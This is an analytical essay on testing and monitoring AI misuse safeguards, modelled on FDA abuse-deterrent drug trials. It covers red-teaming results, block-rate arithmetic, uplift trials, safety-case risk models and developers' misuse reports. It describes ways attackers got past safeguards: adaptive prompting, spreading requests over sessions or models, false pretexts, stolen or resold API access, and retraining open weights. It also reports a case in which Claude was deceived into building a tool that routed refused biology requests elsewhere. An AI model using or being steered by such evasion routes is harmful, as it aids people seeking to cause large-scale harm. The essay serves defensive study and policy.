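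The answer also depends on who is attacking. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer worried about novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 considers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, separately from well-resourced teams that lack a rare specialist. Google DeepMind starts from the harm, traces the main foreseeable paths to it, and asks what minimum abilities a model would need for each. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the main risk areas as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear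 threats.

Once a developer has chosen an attacker, the tests correspond roughly to FDA's:

| Tablet test | AI counterpart | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory manipulation | Red-teaming | How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards |
| Blood levels | Grading a bypassed model's answers | How much of the model's ability survives the bypass |
| Drug liking | Uplift trials | How much the model helps people of a given skill |
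| Comparator product | Other available models and tools | What a bypass adds to what attackers already have |

### Red-teaming

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can also use Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest pair, released in November, keeps this arrangement.

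Before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic reported that none had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful help. The table gives results for individual testers, most of whom were trying to get the model to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The Fable 5 results come from SC Media, a security news site, and the Fable 5.1 results come from Anthropic's system card.

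| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Older model with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Older model with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| Private bounty | Fable 5's safeguards | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
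| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two questions |

Anthropic's automated attacker, which can make up to 400 calls to the protected model, did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the records and classed one as work its policy allows. Six of the other ten produced no working exploit, and in the remaining four the testers got one only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do comparable work on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 contributed little. Giving the same testers only the weaker model for the same number of hours would test this. In FDA's trials, the comparator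 goes through the same procedure as the new product, so nobody has to rely on such an expectation.

Two of the firms tested Fable 5's safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. FDA wants companies to test the tablet they intend to sell, and the same reasoning applies to AI models. An attack on the older model may fail because the safeguards stopped it or because the model was too weak to carry it out. SC Media reported that another partner did test the final version, using 30 publicly known bypass techniques. The model complied with none of the partner's single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection.

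Most of these testers worked under contract to Anthropic, and Anthropic decided which of their findings counted. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying red-teamers a bonus for success, dropping those who do much worse than the rest, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. They also recommend that the developer not train its safeguards on the red team's requests, except through the routine repairs it would make after release, because the safeguards might otherwise end up stopping only these testers. OpenAI checks that its model GPT-6 Astra resists bypasses found in earlier rounds. This check is useful, but it can't show how well the model will resist new ones.

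Independent testers can find what a company's own tests miss, as FDA's chemists did with Opana ER. Government institutes come closest to filling that role for AI. OpenAI gave the UK institute access to unreleased versions of its safeguards and to models with some protections removed, and it switched off selected safeguards for some tests. With that access, testers can find out which safeguard is stopping an attack and whether another would stop it if that one failed.

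Even then, people can disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real bypass. FDA had the same difficulty deciding how much extracted drug made a tablet a failure.

### What a 99 percent block rate means

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique the researchers found over 99 percent of the time.

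That sounds close to complete protection, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt fails independently with probability b, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − bⁿ.

If a safeguard blocks each attempt independently with probability b = 0.99, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 percent over 100 attempts and 95 percent over 300.

| Attempts blocked | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | In 300 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
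|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

To keep the chance of any success in 300 attempts at 5 percent, a safeguard could let through only about one attempt in 5,850. It also matters how useful the model's answer is when an attempt gets through. Anthropic reported that in the rare cases its new classifier missed, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

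Real attempts are not independent. The formula overstates the risk if a safeguard blocks a particular request every time, because repeating the request achieves nothing, and understates it if the attacker learns from each failure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that both models resisted most automated attacks, but attacks that adapted to the model's responses accounted for most of the successes.

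The formula also applies only when one success is enough. Someone who needs 50 separate answers, with a 1 percent chance of getting each one per attempt, will make about 5,000 attempts on average. With a universal bypass, the same person has to succeed only once and can then get an answer to any question. This is why testers care so much about universal bypasses, and why two safeguards with the same block rate can offer very different protection.

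A long run of failed attempts also doesn't rule out a low success rate. When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For the 6,700 prompts that 10a Labs tried, that upper limit is about one success in 2,200 attempts. At that rate, someone making 300 attempts would have a 13 percent chance of at least one success. The prompts covered different tasks and some were surely better than others, so these figures indicate only the scale of the uncertainty.

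Block rates can also make a system look weaker than it is. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity bypasses, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 59 percent. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood everything FAR.AI tried. OpenAI presents the refusal rates as a measure of the model's own training, but an attacker must also get past classifiers and account monitoring. GovAI wants developers to judge safeguards separately for each way they offer a model, since the same model may have different protections on different platforms.

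### Attacker effort and account bans

Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards with a curve instead of a block rate. Experts choose a set of harmful requests to represent a path to harm, and each red-teamer tries to get them answered. The curve shows how many requests the red-teamer has gotten answered after each hour spent evading the safeguards. Turk and colleagues wanted a similar experiment for opioid tablets.

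Testers can also measure effort in money. FAR.AI estimated that a general bypass of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000. That would put off most opportunists, but it is less than half of what the novice described by Clymer and colleagues might have to spend.

Bans raise the effort needed for misuse by limiting the number of attempts per account, and nearly all of their value comes from how hard it is to open a new account. Suppose a developer bans any account at its tenth blocked request. With a 99 percent block rate, each account has a 9.6 percent chance of getting a request through before the ban, so an attacker needs about 30 accounts for a 95 percent chance of success. If each account takes a minute to open, opening all 30 takes half an hour. If identity checks lengthen that to a day per account, it takes a month.

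Clymer and colleagues therefore test bans separately. Members of their main red team keep their accounts, because constant bans would leave less time to look for bypasses and make the results more erratic. Whenever the system would have banned a member, it tells them and adds time to their score. A second team tries to get around the identity checks to measure how much time to add. Testers can't use illegal methods, such as buying stolen identities, so experts estimate the effect of those.

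A developer can also tighten safeguards for a suspicious account before banning it. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers high risk. An attacker's attempts may therefore not be independent, because many failures could lead to stricter refusals that make later attempts less likely to succeed.

### Whether a bypassed model keeps its ability

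A model may give a poor answer even after a user gets past its safeguards, just as a crushed tablet may not raise blood levels quickly. Clymer and colleagues grade every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without safeguards. A count of successes would not distinguish between two bypasses that each got 50 requests answered, even if the answers averaged 0.3 for one and 0.9 for the other.

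The grading creates a problem of its own, because an attacker doesn't know which answers are wrong. A novice who follows a bad one may lose weeks. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to run the test:

- Testers don't know the correct answer and lose points heavily for submitting a wrong one. This is the most realistic method.
- Testers don't know the answer but can keep submitting, perhaps once every five minutes, and see their score each time.
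- Testers know the answer in advance and have to get the model to produce it.

The example uses the second method, which makes the tester's job easier than the attacker's and so should overestimate what an attacker could get. The third method makes the tester's job even easier, but it still works when testers have seen the questions before.

GovAI asks developers to report how their models perform once someone has bypassed the safeguards. Much of the published evidence instead measures models with their safeguards either off or intact. Anthropic's cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.1 show what the model can do with its safeguards off. On most of its products, the company sends requests blocked by Fable 5.1's classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8, and it reports that Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like that older model on cybersecurity tests. Because the classifiers consistently detected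 those tests, the result is like a blood-level study of an intact tablet, which leaves open the harder question of what happens after someone crushes it.

### How much a model helps people

The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, defined human uplift evaluations as studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in real life, compared with existing tools such as internet search. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and researchers compare the results. Like a drug-liking study, such a trial tests whether the product is worth having after somebody else has removed the protection.

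Few developers had published much of this kind by mid-2025. A comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, lists an uplift trial in which Anthropic tested whether Claude 4 Opus helped people acquire biological weapons, along with many other biological tests. It lists no biological or chemical tests for DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic now says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the trials take a lot of effort and are unlikely to change its assessment.

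Anthropic removed the safeguards from a version of Mythos 5.1 and asked experts to work with it and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means that it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means that it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave a median score of 2. Two of the chemists gave it a 3 and another gave it a 0, and no expert in either field gave it a 4.

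In a second, defensive exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but independent graders could not reliably tell which plans came from them, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

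Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, and seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without it. However, every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how large the gap would have been without it. The participants' opinion is comparable to a liking score, and the opioid trials give reason not to treat such scores as a measure of what people go on to do.

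The same tests suggest that how much a model helps depends on what the user already knows. Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge its advice caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's in-house science fellows also needed their own knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers. A trial with experts could therefore exaggerate the danger from novices, and one with novices could miss what an expert would get from the same model.

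### Comparing a bypass with what attackers already have

In the bypass that led to the export controls, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The bypass looked much less serious after Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. They found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

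Anthropic has since built this comparison into a draft scale for rating bypasses in cybersecurity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating combines four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different harmful tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
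- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the whole rating is zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same bypass would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

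FDA's test gets stricter over time as better tablets become the comparator. Anthropic's test gets easier as better models appear elsewhere, because each bypass of Fable then counts for less on its scale.

Anthropic has good reason to measure the harm that a bypass adds, since blocking information that anyone can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify its model's behavior by pointing to the others, and help that was dangerous when one model offered it becomes acceptable once several do. Regulators could avoid this by comparing the harm from a bypass with the harm already possible using available tools, and also comparing the safeguard's strength with that of the best safeguard on the market, as FDA does with tablets. The second comparison needs shared tests of the kind GovAI recommends, including how often each safeguard blocks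 harmless requests, because otherwise a developer could rank first by refusing nearly everything.

### Turning the results into an argument

The UK institute's last step is a written justification, which many developers call a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a UK defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In the simplest version, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Once the model has that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient.

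Such arguments consist of numbered claims, so critics can challenge a specific one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this form to address the danger that models might act against their developers' wishes. Clymer and colleagues apply it to misuse. Their main claim, that the protected model adds less than a set amount of expected harm, rests on smaller claims, including that the harmful requests are representative and that the red team is more skilled than the novices it stands in for.

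To connect red-teaming results to harm, they use a model with four main quantities. Let a be the number of people who attempt the harm each year, D the expected damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. Then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change p(t) by slowing misuse. If someone makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the evasion time measured by the red team. The developer calculates the risk with the protected model and subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

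In a hypothetical example, 20 people a year attempt a project that needs 300 answers, which they get at five a day. Only those who finish can succeed, and each has a 5 percent chance. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days to the project.

| | Days needed | Share willing to spend that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 50% | 0.50 |
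| Model with safeguards | 100 | 10% | 0.10 |

The safeguards reduce the added risk from 0.48 successes a year to 0.08. But only one input to this estimate, the 40 days, came from the red team. If 30 percent of attackers were willing to spend 100 days, the protected model would add 0.28 successes a year instead of 0.08, even though the test results would be the same. Nobody has measured how long attackers persist, and Clymer and colleagues rely on expert estimates. They call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more useful than no model.

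FDA's advisers had the same gap in their evidence about OxyContin users. The AI calculation has an advantage because its assumption about persistence is written down, so someone can challenge it before release.

### Where models differ from tablets

Drug trials average results across users, which makes some sense for tablets. A tablet that deters half the people who would have crushed it does some good, provided they don't turn to something worse. With AI, one capable person who succeeds could do more harm than thousands who fail, and an average can obscure that person's result. The three chemists' scores for Mythos 5.1 average 2, a score none of them gave.

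Developers can partly deal with this by reporting the best red-teamer's result as well as the average, and by choosing testers who are more skilled than the attackers they expect. Clymer and colleagues choose testers this way, but the only attackers they cover are novices. Their argument depends on a separate claim that the model adds no significant risk when anyone else uses it. That claim is getting harder to make. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A developer with such a model needs a second safety case that assumes a stronger attacker and uses correspondingly stronger red-teamers. Averages were also unreliable for opioid tablets, since much of the harm from Opana ER fell on one rural county in Indiana.

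Another objection is that a bypass can spread as text to everyone at once, too fast for tests before release to mean much.

Clymer and colleagues reply by simulating the worst case in advance, in which a universal bypass suddenly becomes public, and calculating how long the risk takes to cross the developer's limit. In their example it takes three months, because a novice's project takes months. A developer that commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month therefore has time to act. Their hypothetical developer also buys bypasses on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. This approach fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and they acknowledge that they have no solution for those.

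The strongest reason to think AI developers are better placed than drugmakers is that they can repair their safeguards faster. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer can update its safeguards every 24 hours. The one well-documented emergency took 18 days. The government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users in between. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. Still, 18 days is much shorter than the five years that reformulated Opana ER spent on the market.

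Test results also go out of date when safeguards change quickly. According to Anthropic, it launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless work. In August it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That was probably good for biologists, but two months after launch, the biology safeguard in use was no longer the one testers had attacked before release. A drugmaker that changed a tablet this much would have to test it again. Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue for as long as the model is available, and GovAI wants developers to report how they reassess their safeguards after each new finding.

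## Misuse of AI after release and the move to other models

A developer that hosts its own AI model receives every request, so it can often watch misuse as it happens. A drugmaker cannot see how its tablets are used after it sells them, and FDA's advisers waited ten years to review what users had done with the new OxyContin. But each developer can see only the use of its own models. If a blocked user moves to another company's model, or runs one on a private computer, the first developer will see only that the misuse stopped.

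### What a developer can see

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators learn of possible misuse from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. Then they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the safeguards.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives a detailed account of a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had apparently failed. The safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because the group had spread the work over many sessions so that no single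 session revealed its purpose.

Developers also cannot see all misuse of their models. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of what users type, and developers lose sight of propaganda once someone posts it. Sometimes nothing in a conversation looks wrong. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude had no way of seeing that the studio had deceived its customers by telling them they were talking to humans.

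### What the counts measure

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company does not offer its service. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study.

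Neither number measures the rate of misuse. Bans rise when misuse rises, but also when detection improves. Accounts are also a poor unit for counting misuse, because one operation can hold thousands of them. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had passed its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which could count as one case or as 5,380.

Developers mostly publish case studies of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that may have been targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Those estimates come from what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify them. In August 2026, OpenAI banned more scam accounts linked to Cambodia and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign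 hijacking ChatGPT*. Google's threat analysts reported in November 2025 that its Gemini model refused a user's request but helped after the user gave a false, innocent reason for it.

The influence campaigns in these reports mostly attracted little attention. Two Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) drew little or no visible engagement, and a fake think tank in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) seems to have reached few people. A developer can therefore ban an account and report the ban as a success without having prevented much harm.

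Apart from a single case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse Anthropic described involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which looks encouraging for strong safeguards. However, Fable 5 came out in June and was unavailable for 18 days, so it was available for little more than two months of the period. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable and new, so they can't show how common misuse was on any model.

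### Where blocked users go

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber attacks, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by three of its officials that warned of a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the officials as saying that attackers combined automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which other software uses a model, and these resellers sell that access without the developer's permission.

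*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had seen the rise since September but gave no figures. They stressed that none of the weaknesses under attack was new, but the attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

This is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models and resold access, but much weaker evidence that safeguards made them switch, because the officials did not say whether the attackers had first tried a protected model and failed. Someone who picks an open model because it is cheap has not been deterred by safeguards. Researchers could ask OxyContin users entering treatment why they had switched drugs, but nobody has surveyed hackers about why they chose a particular model.

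Developers' own reports do contain cases in which a block came first:

| Where the user goes | Reported example | Who can still see the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts with the same developer | Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 | The same developer, if it recognises the user |
| A weaker model from the same developer | A bird flu researcher used Anthropic's least capable models | The same developer |
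| Another company's model | A platform for biologists forwarded requests that Claude would refuse | The other company |
| A model on the user's own computer | Chinese operatives used locally run models in influence campaigns | Nobody, until the harm appears |

The biologists' platform is the clearest example of substitution. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to give a virus new properties, including easier transmission. Anthropic investigated and found that the request had come from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not sell Claude. The platform's developers had already built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

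Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the other companies affected. The operator returned within days. The developers then built an automatic check that submitted forbidden biology requests and reported an error if Claude received any of them. They had Claude do much of the programming and told it the task was meant to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results.

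Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm, so the case may not be misuse in the sense of intentional harm. It still shows how easily a refused request can be sent to another model. When a platform switches models automatically after a refusal, its users need no extra skill or time and may not know that a model refused their request.

Anthropic could observe why Zhipu, a Chinese developer, switched models. Zhipu was trying to copy the hacking skills of leading American models by training its own model on their answers, which is called distillation. Its staff gave up on Fable after the safeguards spoiled their results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If skilled attackers typically do the same, the least protected of several good models largely determines how much protection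 the others provide.

OpenAI reports a case in which it is less clear what replaced ChatGPT. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so people could have done the planning themselves, without turning to another AI model.

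### Stolen access and divided tasks

Resold access is often stolen. Companies that build products on Claude identify themselves with secret keys, and criminals search public code and apps for keys exposed by mistake. A thief can then use the model for free, and the activity appears under the victim's name. Anthropic describes one French-speaking activist who worked for a month using only stolen keys, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14.

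For the developer, misuse through stolen API keys is a better outcome than a move to a locally run model, because the requests still pass through the developer's filters. But account bans become much less useful, because a ban cuts off the key's owner and the thief can switch to another stolen key. Identity checks on new customers don't help if the attacker never becomes a customer.

Buyers of resold access also take risks. One group sold cheap "Claude" access that ran on a different model, and the group's software stole buyers' passwords. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell models with their safeguards already defeated. A novice can therefore buy someone else's bypass, much as forum users could copy a method for defeating a tablet.

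Users also divide a job among several models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of the people OpenAI banned seemed to be doing this. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for pictures. The studio probably did this for cost and convenience, but the same method defeats safeguards that judge one request at a time. A user can send the harmless-looking steps to the best model and only the step it would refuse to a permissive one. Each company then sees only part of the job, and a red team that tests each model alone will underestimate what the models can do together.

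Some users change the request instead of the model. A Russian operator who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, apparently so that security forces would target them. After Claude refused, the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources. This resembles changing the route by which a drug is taken more than substituting another drug, although here the change seems to have made the result less dangerous.

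### Applying the break-even rule

A deterrent reduces total harm only if s × r is below 1, where s is the share of deterred users who switch and r is the harm of the substitute relative to the original. Heroin was deadlier than painkillers, so r was well above 1. Someone blocked from the best AI model will usually have to use a weaker one. If that makes r less than 1, the safeguard reduces harm even when every blocked user switches.

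But a user who moves to a locally run model also escapes monitoring. Suppose a misuser would do one unit of harm with a hosted model if nobody intervened, and that monitoring and bans would prevent a fraction v of it. The substitute does a fraction q as much harm, and nobody monitors it. Then

r = q / (1 − v).

The values below are invented:

| Substitute's strength, q | Harm that monitoring prevents, v | r | Share who can switch before harm rises |
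|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | All |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Refusals do the most good when the other models a user could switch to are weak, and less good when monitoring works well, because a developer that drives the user away loses the chance to monitor them. For fraud or propaganda, where harm builds up slowly, this is a reason to sometimes watch an account before banning it. Applying the same reasoning to biological weapons would be reckless, because one monitoring failure could be catastrophic.

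The formula probably overstates the loss from switching. A user who tries a hosted model first leaves a record, and a blocked request led Anthropic to the biologists' platform. Running a model locally also hides the planning of an attack but not the attack itself. The NCSC found the current hacking software "noisy", or easy for defenders to spot, though Martin reports that the agency warned future versions may be stealthier.

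The case of the bird flu researcher provides some evidence about q. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help, well short of what its better models could have provided. Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment fits what is known of those models' abilities in biology.

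In hacking, q seems higher and is rising. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November 2026 that attackers get good results from older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are "easy to overcome". The attackers make up for the weaker model with better software around it, which stores information, supplies tools and determines when a person should step in. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber.

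Nobody has published an estimate of v. Some operators returned within days, which suggests that v is low for determined groups. If so, losing sight of them does less harm than it first appears.

The share who switch, s, is also unknown, but other developers could measure part of it by comparing the harmful requests they received before, during and after Fable 5's suspension in June 2026. They could then see whether misuse moved to their models, much as economists compared outcomes before and after the month Purdue changed its tablet. This comparison would miss anyone who moved to a locally run model, and the suspension was short, but it would still be better evidence than individual cases.

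### Why delay and lost capability still matter

Some people still go to considerable trouble to get other models, which suggests that open models are not a full substitute. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in June used ChatGPT, even though the strategy OpenAI had reported in February emphasised locally run Chinese models. OpenAI could not say why. The operators may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient, and in either case losing it would have hindered them.

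A delay helps most where defenders can use it. If open models match a hosted model's hacking skills eight months later, software companies have eight months to find and repair the flaws that the hosted model can detect. Organisations must then install the repairs. The NCSC officials wrote that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks they had seen, which means many victims had not used the time they already had. An eight-month delay gives much less protection against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

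Distillation could shorten the delay. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a distillation campaign it attributes to Alibaba, which has released many of its Qwen models as open weights. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a model trained on another model's answers can gain dangerous abilities even if few of those answers concern biology or hacking, and the original's safeguards do not transfer with them. This would be like drug users being able to make the old OxyContin by studying the new one. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the mechanism is plausible, so developers have a reason to protect models even from users who intend no harm themselves.

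### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded a model, the only safeguards left are those in the weights, and the user can weaken these by retraining the model on a modest amount of new text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from the training data. Their filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. The method also suits biology better than hacking, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software as to write it.

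Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3 and added only slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models. This is the right way to test an open-weight model, because the testers assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what an attacker would then have. It has the usual weakness that someone may find a better way to retrain the model after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

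### Who can act after release

The FDA had more legal authority over OxyContin than any regulator has over most AI models, but it moved slowly. A company that hosts a model can act at once without anyone's permission.

| Power after release | Opioid tablet | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study actual misuse | FDA can require it | The developer has the records | Only indirect evidence, from victims and forums |
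| Change the protection | Needs a new tablet and FDA approval | The developer can update it in days | Only in the next version |
| Withdraw the product | FDA can ask, then start proceedings | The developer can shut it off | Hosting sites can remove it, but downloaded copies remain |

Old tablets eventually ran out after Purdue stopped shipping them, but an attacker with old model weights can keep using a version with poor safeguards long after its developer has released a better one.

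Developers' powers over hosted models help only if developers use them, and the law still requires little of them after someone bypasses a model's safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition includes catastrophic harm that has already occurred, injury caused by stolen model weights, and a model dangerously deceiving its developer. A bypass that has not yet hurt anyone is unlikely to qualify.

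The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it too defines an incident by the harm that follows. The Act's accompanying code of practice is closer to FDA's approach. Companies that sign it must update their risk assessment if they have reason to think its justification has been materially undermined, and a universal bypass might well undermine it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined.

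AI companies in the United States are adopting outside audits by agreement instead of by statute. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know all the standards. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

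These measures also leave developers free to decide what the public learns about misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic believed that no company had previously published evidence of potential biological weapons work on its own service. The FDA could order Purdue to study abuse, overdose and death, but no comparable order requires an AI developer to find out whether the people it blocks give up or continue with another model.
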